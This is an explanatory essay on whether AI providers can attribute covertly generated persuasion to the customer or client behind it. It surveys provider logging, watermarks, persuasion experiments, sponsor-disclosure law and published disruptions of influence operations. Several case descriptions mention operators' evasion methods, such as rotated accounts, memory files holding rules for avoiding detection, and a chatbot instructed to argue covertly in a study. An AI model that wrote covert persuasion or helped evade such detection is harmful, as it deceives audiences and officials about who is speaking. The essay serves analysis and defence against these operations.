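# Should AI model providers be able to attribute generated persuasion to the customer who commissioned it?

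## What does it mean to attribute generated persuasion to a customer?

Attribution means working out who is responsible for something whose author is unknown or disguised, such as a painting, a computer break-in or an influence operation. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) defines influence operations as coordinated activities that aim to change what an audience thinks or does, for the benefit of whoever runs them. Some of the people who run these operations now use AI models to write their posts, comments and articles. This gives investigators a possible new source of evidence, because the *provider*, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, may hold a record linking the text to an account.

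The *customer* is the person or organisation that holds the account or contract through which someone used the model. The *commissioning client*, who ordered and paid for the persuasion, may be a different party, and nearly always is in influence-for-hire, the trade in covert persuasion. The phrase "the customer who commissioned it" can therefore refer to two parties who have never met.

### One commission, end to end

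Suppose a mining company wants a permit for an open-pit copper mine, and the regional council has opened a public consultation. The company hires a public relations firm to "build local support". The firm passes the online work to a content shop, a small business that produces posts in bulk for anyone who pays. The content shop subscribes to a writing application. The application's maker has no model of its own, so it sends each request through a cloud service to a model that an AI company developed. The model generates two hundred comments in the voices of forty invented local residents, and the content shop posts them on a social network under forty fake names.

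| Party | What it can see | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Mining company | Its contract with the PR firm, invoices, progress reports | The prompts, the model, perhaps the fake accounts |
| PR firm | The client's name, the brief, its contract with the content shop | Which AI tools the shop uses |
| Content shop | The brief, the prompts, the outputs, the fake accounts | The client's name, if the PR firm kept it back |
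| Application maker | The shop's login and payment details, its prompts and outputs | Where the text ends up, who ordered it |
| Cloud service | The application maker's account and, for some models, stored prompts and outputs | The content shop |
| Model developer | Sometimes nothing about this job at all | The prompts, the content shop, the client |
| Social network | The posts, the fake accounts, their timing and connection data | The prompts, the payments |

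The row for the model developer reflects how Bedrock works, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS offers other companies' models. The developer made the model that wrote the comments but does not receive customers' prompts and outputs, according to AWS's *Data retention* documentation. Whether AWS itself stores them depends on the model. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days. Some customers can get an exemption. AWS keeps no prompts or outputs for Claude Opus 4.8. If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the account, which in the example is the application maker's.

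A provider's rules can cover people the provider has no record of. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who come through cloud services and resellers, and the end users of other companies' applications. If the content shop uses Claude, it is therefore bound by Anthropic's rules, though Anthropic may not know the shop exists.

If the application maker bought access directly from the developer, the developer could see the prompts, but they would all arrive under the application maker's account, mixed with those of every other user. Providers have built partial remedies. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks application makers to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a scrambled version of the end user's name or email address. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page explains that this lets OpenAI block one end user without blocking the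 rest of the organisation. In the example, OpenAI could learn that all forty residents came from a single user, but not who that user was. The identifier is also optional.

Anthropic is testing a feature that lets an intermediary register the customer behind a request. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* documentation lists fields for a name, a country and a type of entity, plus a setting that separates an application's end users from companies to which the intermediary resells access. All of these details are optional and supplied by the intermediary, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* reference states that Anthropic does not verify them. Gateways such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers' models, add another layer. OpenRouter's *User tracking* guide explains that requests without an end-user identifier share one account-level identity upstream, so many people can appear to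 the model provider as a single user.

All this assumes that the content shop uses one model throughout. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different points in their work. The shop could draft with one company's model and translate with another's. It could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, and then no provider would see the work.

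### Four levels of attribution

Computer security faced a similar confusion earlier. Clark and Landau argued that "the attribution problem" was several problems. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin separates three of them: finding the machine, finding the person at the keyboard, and finding the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen working from Greece, has taken over her machine. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a senior officer in Russia's security service. An investigator who names Karen's computer has correctly identified the machine, but has not yet found George or the party ultimately responsible.

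For generated text it makes sense to count four levels: the model, the account, the legal person behind the account, and the commissioning client.

Attributing the two hundred comments to a model means establishing that they came from, say, a particular version of Claude. Any user of that version could have commissioned them. The attribution is useful mainly because investigators then know which company to ask.

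Identifying an account narrows the possibilities a great deal, but two accounts fit in the mining example: the application maker's account at the cloud service and the content shop's account at the application. The cloud service can find only the application maker's account, and the application maker is in the same position as Karen. Calling the application maker the author of the comments would be a false accusation, even though its account sent the requests. Only the application maker can continue the trace to the content shop's account.

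Someone then has to connect that account to a company or a person. The application maker has an email address, a payment card and some connection data. The shop may have signed up under a freelancer's name or through a shell company, or it may have used a login stolen from another subscriber. Lin compares this to a case where a car has killed a pedestrian, and knowing who owns the car does not establish who was driving.

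Suppose the trace identifies the content shop by its registered name. The shop has other clients, and its contract for this job is with the PR firm. Evidence about the mining company is in invoices, bank transfers and emails, which don't pass through the model unless somebody pastes them in, though operators do sometimes paste in revealing material. Real investigations tend to stall here. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a seller of influence with clients in several countries, whose suspected state links Anthropic could not confirm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced one group of accounts to a private Chinese company that probably worked for provincial governments, but could not establish which institution a second group belonged to.

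The client level also differs in kind from the others. Lin points out that an organisation's leader may express a general wish and a subordinate may then go further than the leader wanted. The mining company asked for local support. It may have known that this meant invented residents, it may have preferred not to know, or the content shop may have improvised. Even complete records would not settle how much a client must have known before one can say that it commissioned covert persuasion, and Lin is right that attribution to the client depends far more on legal and political judgement than the other kinds do.

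Analysts can try to identify the client directly by asking who benefits. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) sorts evidence into technical traces, patterns of behaviour, and context, which includes possible beneficiaries. In the example, the mining company is the obvious beneficiary, but landowners and haulage firms would gain too. An opponent of the mine could also plant clumsy fakes to discredit it; Microsoft warns of such "false flag" efforts between states. For this reason, Microsoft's analysts give each judgement a low-to-high confidence rating, and even a high rating "still carries a risk of being wrong". An attribution needs both a level and a confidence rating, because a provider can be nearly certain of the account and only guessing at the client.

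Partial attribution can still be useful. Smith and colleagues describe levels of attribution for state operations, from "actors based in X country" to named individuals who work for a named organisation on a government's behalf. They think an investigator can build a credible case without reaching the most specific level. How specific the attribution must be depends on its purpose. Identifying the account is enough to cut off the supply of comments, at least for a while, but a lawsuit requires a legal person to sue. The name of the client would most help the council, which wants to know whether forty residents really support the mine.

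### What makes persuasion covert

Persuasion is covert when it hides from its audience who is speaking or who is paying, whether or not its claims are true. The two hundred comments would be covert even if they were accurate about jobs and tax revenue. A brochure full of errors would not be covert if it carried the mining company's own logo, because readers could see where it came from.

Anthropic's policy draws roughly this line, treating disinformation separately from deceptive campaigns. The second category covers hiding who sponsored a message meant to sway the public or officials, inventing people to make a view look widely held, spreading content through outlets that only pretend to be independent, and selling any of this as a service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert operations more broadly, as deceptive attempts to sway opinion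 or politics that hide the actors' true identity or intentions. Intentions are hard to use as a test because few advertisers state all of theirs. Concealment of the source is a narrower test, and an outsider has some chance of checking it.

By this definition, much AI-written persuasion is not covert. If the mining company publishes a generated opinion piece under its own name, that is openly signed advocacy. If its chief executive delivers a speech that a model or a hired writer drafted, that is ghostwriting. The speech expresses the executive's position, and the executive has put their name to it and can answer for it. Ordinary marketing is not covert either, as long as people can recognise it as advertising and see who is selling.

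Between these and the forty fake residents lie cases on which reasonable people will disagree:

- A real resident signs a letter that the content shop drafted. She exists and may well believe every word, but the council does not know that the company organised and paid for the letter.
- A group called something like Friends of the Valley has real members and gets nearly all its money from the mine. It discloses this in an annual filing that nobody reads.
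- A geologist with a consulting contract from the company writes in favour of the mine and does not mention the contract.
- A miner's daughter comments under a pseudonym because her neighbours oppose the project. She conceals her name, but she speaks for herself, and readers can see that the name is not a real one.

The resident, the group and the geologist all hide a sponsor, to different degrees, and sponsor-disclosure laws cover only some arrangements of this kind. The pseudonymous commenter has no sponsor to hide. Withholding a name seems different from using false names to make one speaker look like forty, and a definition that treated the two alike would cover many ordinary internet users. Governments are also a hard case, because some of their concealed influence work is lawful. Anthropic's policy allows the company to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers,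 though that provision does not mention covert persuasion.

Concealment is hard for providers to detect because it happens at publication, after they have seen the text. A paragraph in favour of the mine is the same whether the company or a fake resident signs it. Sometimes the prompt reveals the plan, for instance by asking for forty different residents with different ages and grievances. But if the content shop asks only for "forty short comments supporting the project" and adds the names later, the provider's records look like marketing until somebody matches them with the posts.

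### Ability, duty and disclosure

Arguments about whether providers "should attribute" persuasion tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a provider should set up its systems so that it can trace a text to a customer. The second is whether the law should require providers to have this ability even if neither they nor their customers want it. The third is who may be told what the provider can find out: the social network, the council, the police, a court, a newspaper, or the people the text targeted.

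Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. One could want providers to be able to trace text and still oppose a duty to do so, because that duty would end zero data retention (ZDR), under which a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. A legislature could impose a duty and allow disclosure only on a judge's order. A provider can also act on an attribution by closing the customer's account, without disclosing the attribution to anyone.

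They are not fully independent, though. If nobody kept a record, no court order will produce one. If a record exists, it can leak, or a later government can demand it under looser rules than those in force when the provider began keeping it. This gives some people a reason to object to the ability itself.

Investigators can also choose how much to disclose. Smith and colleagues note that investigators with good evidence may decide not to attribute publicly, for example to protect a secret source. They suggest that an investigator could instead describe the kind of evidence that supports a conclusion without sharing the evidence itself.

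### The tools

Four kinds of tool affect whether a provider can attribute text to a customer. The simplest is the log, a provider's stored record of prompts, outputs, account details and technical data. An investigator who has one of the two hundred comments can search the log for a matching output and see which account generated it. This works only within the retention window, the period before the provider deletes the log. Under zero data retention (ZDR), there is no stored text to search.

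A per-customer watermark is a hidden mark in the text itself that identifies the customer. The provider creates it by slightly biasing the model's choice of words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the output. Anyone with the key could then identify the customer from the published comment alone, if enough of the pattern survives editing.

Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file about how the file was made and with what tool. It suits images and video better than comments, because the metadata does not carry over when someone copies and pastes text into a social network.

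Identity checks apply to the account, not the text. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, common in banking, require a company to verify who its customer is and, in stricter forms, who owns or directs that customer. Some checks already exist without such a duty. OpenAI advises application makers to have users log in and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic is introducing document checks for a few uses. In the mining example, a strict check on the content shop would reveal the shop's registered name and its owner's, but not the mining company's, because the mining company does not own the shop and has no contract with it.

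## Why does it matter who paid for a persuasive message?

Tracing generated text costs money and requires somebody to keep records of what people write, so it needs a justification. The usual one is that AI models persuade people very effectively, and that people would resist if they knew who was behind the message. The claim about effectiveness is well supported in paid surveys but much less so outside them. Only some kinds of knowledge about the source make people resist.

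### How persuasive are the models?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to win them over to a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

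Further training after a model's main training run raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than one point. The most persuasive conversations were generally those with the most checkable claims, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Further training also raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to about nine, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. An operator who could train a model this way would lose little persuasiveness by avoiding providers.

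A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled human persuaders using 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. A model limited to human message length and typing speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, so the advantage seems to come mostly from the volume of text. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

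Campaigns already buy advertising, so it makes sense to compare models with adverts too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. Conversations with four models raised support for allowing undocumented immigrants to pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Views of candidates seem harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

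All these experiments paid people to engage with an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted. Support for a $1,500 monthly payment moved about one percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a broader three-question index showed a barely detectable shift. In a separate group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The stealth chatbot had few opportunities to make its case. Four in ten of its users never saw it mention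 basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage the subject.

The mining company's two hundred comments from the previous section are static texts rather than conversations, and the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Those results still imply that the message shifted views by about seven points, but among people who had agreed to read it. More importantly, the forty invented residents influence the council mainly by giving it false evidence about what local people think. A councillor could find every comment unconvincing and still conclude that the town wants the mine. None of these experiments measures that effect, which is probably a better reason to worry about fake comments than how persuasively they are written.

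### Does knowing the source change anything?

Telling people that AI wrote a message does very little to change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone believed the AI label. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, but people can rate an argument lower and still move towards its conclusion.

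Campaign advertising provides some contrary evidence. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, viewers' approval of an advert's message fell sharply when a notice said that AI had "manipulated or generated" it. That wording suggests fakery, which may explain the difference.

Disclosing a message's purpose can reduce its persuasive effect more than labelling it as AI-generated. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that spoke for an unnamed campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. This group also found the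 campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

That is only weak support for attribution, because much less information can also protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a general warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade cut persuasion by nearly half. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference. A social network could print such a warning without tracing anyone, but the warning would not help a council decide which comments to disregard.

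Experiments on sponsors address the question of who paid more directly. In *Online political adverts*, Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) showed Labour and Conservative supporters real Facebook adverts under different sponsors' names. In the first experiment, people trusted an advert about one point more on a seven-point scale when it carried their own party's name than when it carried the opposing party's. Adverts under the names of bland, unfamiliar groups, such as the fictional "Atmospheric Rescue", avoided much of the distrust shown towards the opposing party. When the sponsor appeared only in small print, there was no reliable difference in trust between the two parties' names, though the bland groups kept a small advantage over the opposing party.

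American research has found similar results. A UC Davis policy brief reports that adverts naming only a vaguely titled group were mostly as effective as adverts with no disclosure. Naming the group's funders seems to make more difference. *Examining the effect of disclaimer options on the effectiveness of group advertising* cites two studies in which listing top donors made a group's adverts less effective. Readers also have to notice the disclosure. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* describes a 2022 experiment with 2,555 Americans in which Twitter's "state-affiliated media" tags had no measurable effect on belief in false claims. Between 15% and 31% of participants correctly recalled the tag they had seen.

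To tell readers something useful, investigators therefore have to trace the comments to the mining company, whose name is the hardest to get. If they identify only the model, they can tell readers that AI wrote the comments, which readers mostly ignore. If they identify the content shop, they have a company name that means as little to the public as Atmospheric Rescue.

Knowing the source can also lead people to misjudge a message. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. A message saying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party cut persuasion by 28%, even though the model was arguing for the expert consensus. Councillors who learn that the mine paid for a comment might likewise dismiss accurate figures about jobs. People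 need to know whose interests a speaker represents, and how many speakers there are, to judge what they are reading. The case for attribution should rest on that need rather than on making messages less persuasive.

### What the law already requires

Congress required some sponsors to be identified long before AI models existed. It passed the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, largely in response to Nazi propaganda. The act covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, company or individual. Unless an exemption applies, they must register with the Justice Department, file details of their contracts and payments, and label the material they distribute with the foreign client's name. Officials can inspect a registered agent's records, but they generally need a criminal investigation to force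 anyone who hasn't registered to hand over documents. Disclosure is also incomplete online. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, notes that the Russian state broadcaster RT had to register in 2017, but that the department has not required online distributors to disclose foreign control of the content they carry.

American "paid for by" notices come from federal election law. They apply to political committees' public communications, to adverts that call for a federal candidate's election or defeat, and to certain broadcasts that mention a candidate shortly before a vote. The notice must say who paid and whether a candidate authorised the message. The Federal Election Commission can subpoena records if four of its members vote to investigate a suspected breach. Online, the rules mainly cover messages that someone has paid to place on another party's site or app, so a fake resident's comment,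 which costs nothing to publish, generally falls outside them. A dispute over a copper mine is outside them anyway, because no federal candidate is involved.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers much more, including paid messages designed to influence an election, a referendum, or a legislative or regulatory process, down to the local level. The advert must name its sponsor and any organisation that ultimately controls the sponsor. Businesses that prepare or place political adverts must ask whether a message is political, pass the sponsor's details to the publisher, and keep records for seven years, which national authorities can demand to see. On paper, these rules make a message attributable to the client who commissioned it. If they covered the mining campaign, the PR firm and the content shop would both have to record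 who had ordered the work.

But the system depends on the sponsor declaring itself. A content shop posing as forty residents declares nothing, and its comments look like personal political opinions, which the regulation exempts. Lawyers could also dispute whether a decision on a single mining permit is a "regulatory process". The model provider probably has no duty here, because the regulation excludes purely ancillary services and, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, does not govern AI chatbots.

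Many undisclosed AI-written posts break no sponsor-identification rule in the United States. More of them probably break one in the EU, but no authority there is in a good position to notice. A provider's records would be more useful in the EU, where they could help enforce an existing duty.

### What attribution is for

A sponsor's name can be useful even if voters never read it. Britain's Elections Act 2022 requires online political adverts to name the promoter and anyone on whose behalf the promoter is publishing. Stafford and colleagues found little evidence that these disclosures help voters recognise partisan adverts, but the Electoral Commission also wants them to help police and prosecutors enforce spending rules.

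Enforcement can require any of the upper three levels of attribution. A provider enforcing its own terms needs to identify only the account, while a regulator imposing a fine needs to identify a legal person. Prosecutors bringing a case under a law like FARA need evidence about the client beyond its name, because they must show that the foreign party requested or directed the work.

Deterrence depends on who suffers when a campaign is exposed. Closing the content shop's account is a nuisance to the shop, which can open another, and barely affects the mining company. If the mining company's name is published, it could lose the permit. To deter clients, investigators have to identify them often enough for the risk to seem real. Some indirect evidence suggests that exposure hurts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observed a demand for penalties, and *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with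 1,500 people on public health messages, found that revealing the use of AI afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. Neither experiment tested whether the fear of exposure stops anyone from commissioning covert persuasion.

Suppose one of the forty residents defames a hydrologist by naming her and accusing her of falsifying groundwater samples. She can ask the social network to remove the comment without knowing who wrote it, but to claim damages she needs a person or company to sue. The content shop may be abroad or have no money, so she would rather sue the mining company. She would then probably have to show that the company ordered or approved the accusation. A log proving that the shop generated the comment would be good evidence against the shop but weak evidence against the company.

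A partial trace is most useful for informing the public. If the council learns that one account generated all forty voices, it can stop counting them as forty people, even if nobody names the account holder. Researchers who study how influence operations work can also learn a lot from an account without knowing who holds it. But the public needs the client's name to know who was trying to influence the decision.

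### The objection from small audiences

Most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed seem to have reached few real people. If so, identifying the sponsors of these failed campaigns may not justify an elaborate tracing system that reduces privacy. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues lends this objection some support, since it suggests that covert persuasion is difficult even when the persuader controls the chatbot that people use every day.

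Audience size is a poor measure for some campaigns, though. A comment aimed at a regional council needs to reach only its members, who may number only a few dozen.

Defenders of attribution also reply that providers see an operation before it has built an audience, so small audiences may partly result from early detection. The exposed operations may also be the clumsy ones, because those that stay hidden are not counted. Both points are plausible, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure undetected operations.

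Even if the reply is right, it supports less than its defenders want, because a provider can stop an operation early by finding and closing the account, and the client's name doesn't help it do either. Before publication, the provider also has the least evidence about the client and may have no evidence of deception. If it waits, investigators can match the text to published posts and perhaps trace the payments, but the council may have voted by then.

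## How do AI companies trace influence operations today, and how far do they get?

AI companies adopted a practice that social networks had developed. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, began regularly announcing that it had removed networks of accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning working together to mislead people about who is behind the accounts. Because the rule concerned behaviour, Facebook could remove a network without deciding whether its posts were true.

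Some of the networks belonged to businesses, and Facebook named them. In May 2019 it identified Archimedes Group, an Israeli firm, as the operator of a network aimed mainly at African countries. In October 2020 it banned Rally Forge, an American marketing firm, and also named two organisations the firm had worked for, Turning Point USA and Inclusive Conservation Group. Facebook had therefore traced the work to the clients who commissioned it, although *The Washington Post* had already exposed part of the campaign. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Meta also linked Spamouflage, the largest covert operation it had disrupted, to Chinese law enforcement.

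By then, Spamouflage's operators were also using OpenAI's tools to write comments and debug a website aimed at Chinese dissidents. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI partly credits years of detailed reporting by social networks and independent researchers for making its investigations possible. But a model provider has different evidence, because it may see operators choosing targets and drafting material before any post appears.

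### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Seven of the investigations began with Anthropic's own detection systems or with inquiries already under way. The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned operator returning to its platform. Social networks also pass on leads. For example, a lead from WhatsApp started the inquiry described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

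Outside researchers can supply a lead that a provider would struggle to find alone. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices of a little over €20 each for subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude. The billing address was a block of tourist flats in Madrid, and one invoice carried the name of a Frenchman who had worked at the embassy in the Central African Republic. The researchers traced the email addresses to a coordinator of Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. When they told OpenAI, it found a group of linked accounts and suspended them. Anthropic credits a tip from the same researchers for its own Central African case. Both companies presumably already had the billing details, but the researchers were the ones who recognised the email addresses.

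Once they have a lead, investigators read the account's prompts and outputs. Much of this material falls into what OpenAI calls a grey zone. Requests for translations, code and web pages, for example, could equally be ordinary work. The accounts that OpenAI suspended after the tip about the invoices had mostly been used to translate and summarise press reviews. The Kenyan operator was easier to spot because the requests were for batches of exactly fifty tweets meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

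Investigators also look for the operator's other accounts. A single operator in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts but used a custom program, "fake_news_3.py", that always requested fifteen headlines, three invented stories and fifteen image prompts. Such a regular pattern is presumably easy to search for. In another case, supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition movement shared no account infrastructure, but they all used the same AI agent platform, and Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. The platform's memory files held lists of banned words and rules for avoiding detection.

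Investigators search for the text online to find out where it went. A post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, matched Claude's output word for word. Exact matches are strong evidence, but short or reworded comments are much harder to match. Timing can also reveal an operation. On 11 September 2025, several supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

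Companies can also find evidence in public records and in the published material itself. In August 2026, OpenAI investigated the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", so it had probably been machine-translated from Russian or a related language. OpenAI still could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

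The investigators then judge how sure they are. Intelligence agencies usually rate the likelihood of a conclusion separately from the quality of the evidence for it, and use "high confidence" to describe the evidence. AI companies are less systematic. OpenAI wrote that the Burke accounts "very likely" came from Russia. Anthropic claimed high confidence in two of its nine influence cases and otherwise used phrases such as "we assess" and "plausibly aligned". In describing its method, Anthropic explains how it measures an operation's reach but gives no scale for confidence, so readers cannot tell what evidence it requires before claiming high confidence.

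Confidence ratings are most informative when a company gives a separate one for each question. In a surveillance case from the same report, Anthropic found that an operator's interests matched those of Chinese state security, but had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than part of the security service itself.

Finally, the company bans the accounts, builds detectors for similar behaviour and shares "indicators", such as domain names, account handles and server addresses, with social networks and other AI companies. It may also inform the authorities. Some operators come back after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that OpenAI had reported on a year earlier, and Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts.

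### How far the attributions reach

The table summarises the nine cases in Anthropic's report. The last column gives a rating of each operation's spread, from 1 (lowest) to 6.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Main evidence | Attribution level reached | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content, Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Staff contracts, scripts and talking points; outside identification of the people involved | Client: Politology, which Anthropic believes Russian foreign intelligence controls | 4 |
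| About 70 fake news sites | Continuing investigation in the region | Shared hosting, registrations from France, near-simultaneous articles | Legal person: LKM Company, a French advertising agency; paying customers unconfirmed | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detection | Software, dashboards, the operator's own marketing documents | Legal person: BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company; no client named | 2 |
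| Russian state-media production | Internal detection | Outputs that matched published and broadcast items | Client: state outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT (high confidence) | Not rated |
| Iranian state propaganda | Internal investigation | Operators named their employers; branded documents; public sources | Client: three named state institutions | 3 |
| Fake news for Bangladesh's Awami League | Internal investigation | 29 accounts, one program, the operator's own notes | One operator, located but not publicly named; no proof that the party directed or paid for the work | 3 |
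| Exiled Iranian opposition | Internal investigation | Shared playbook, references to a contract and to the movement's leaders | Organisation: staff of the movement's media; central direction likely but unverified | 2 |
| Political tweets, Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of fifty posts, a template also used for shops' advertising | Account only; operator unidentified | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigation | Instruction file that named senior officials as recipients | Client: United Arab Emirates (UAE) government officials (high confidence) | 3 |

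Anthropic identified the client mostly where the operator worked for the organisation that wanted the propaganda, or reported directly to it. In the simplest example, the users of the Iranian accounts worked within or on behalf of the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a provincial Islamic Propaganda Office and the Bina Cultural Observatory, so identifying the operators largely identified the clients.

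LKM was one of two firms that sold influence commercially. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. It rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which suggests it had several customers. It also published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, typically favourable to the Congolese government, and Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in Congo's conflict with Rwanda. But Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that any government directed the work, so its suspicion rests largely on who stood to benefit.

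BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri sold a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts and profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on an account belonging to the sitting prime minister. This does not establish that the prime minister's side hired the firm, because BBS might have inflated the numbers as a demonstration to win business, or a supporter might have paid. BBS was also pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

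Anthropic got even less far in tracing the Kenyan and Bangladeshi operations. The Kenyan operator praised a government minister and attacked the opposition, and used the same template to promote retail brands. This looks like the work of a marketer with several clients, but Anthropic does not know who it was. In Bangladesh the stories consistently favoured the Awami League, which has been out of power since an uprising in 2024. The operator could have been a paid contractor or an enthusiast, and Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

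OpenAI has had similar difficulty with commercial operators. In October 2026 it exposed an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", that used seven invented journalists to pitch articles to real publications. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the activity resembled a for-hire campaign but did not attribute it to any specific actor. OpenAI also judged "Stop News" to be consistent with a marketing company's work. In both cases, the evidence suggested a type of business but did not establish who the client was.

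### Why the prompts reveal more than the posts

Operators remove any trace of the client from what they publish, but they are much less careful with what they type into the model. The operator of the UAE campaign kept a file of standing instructions that Claude received across hundreds of sessions. The file set out a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an international Islamist movement, and named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator kept all this out of the public material. It ghostwrote two speeches for the UN Human Rights Council under instructions that neither should mention the UAE, and published human rights reports under an identity copied from a real Swiss organisation. A diplomat who heard the speeches could not have connected them to the UAE from the text, and even a hidden mark identifying the customer's account would not have named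 the officials.

Much of this evidence exists because operators also use AI models for office work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude draft a scoring system for deciding which staff to dismiss, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The Iranian operators hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Some of their documents had the institution's branding in the footer.

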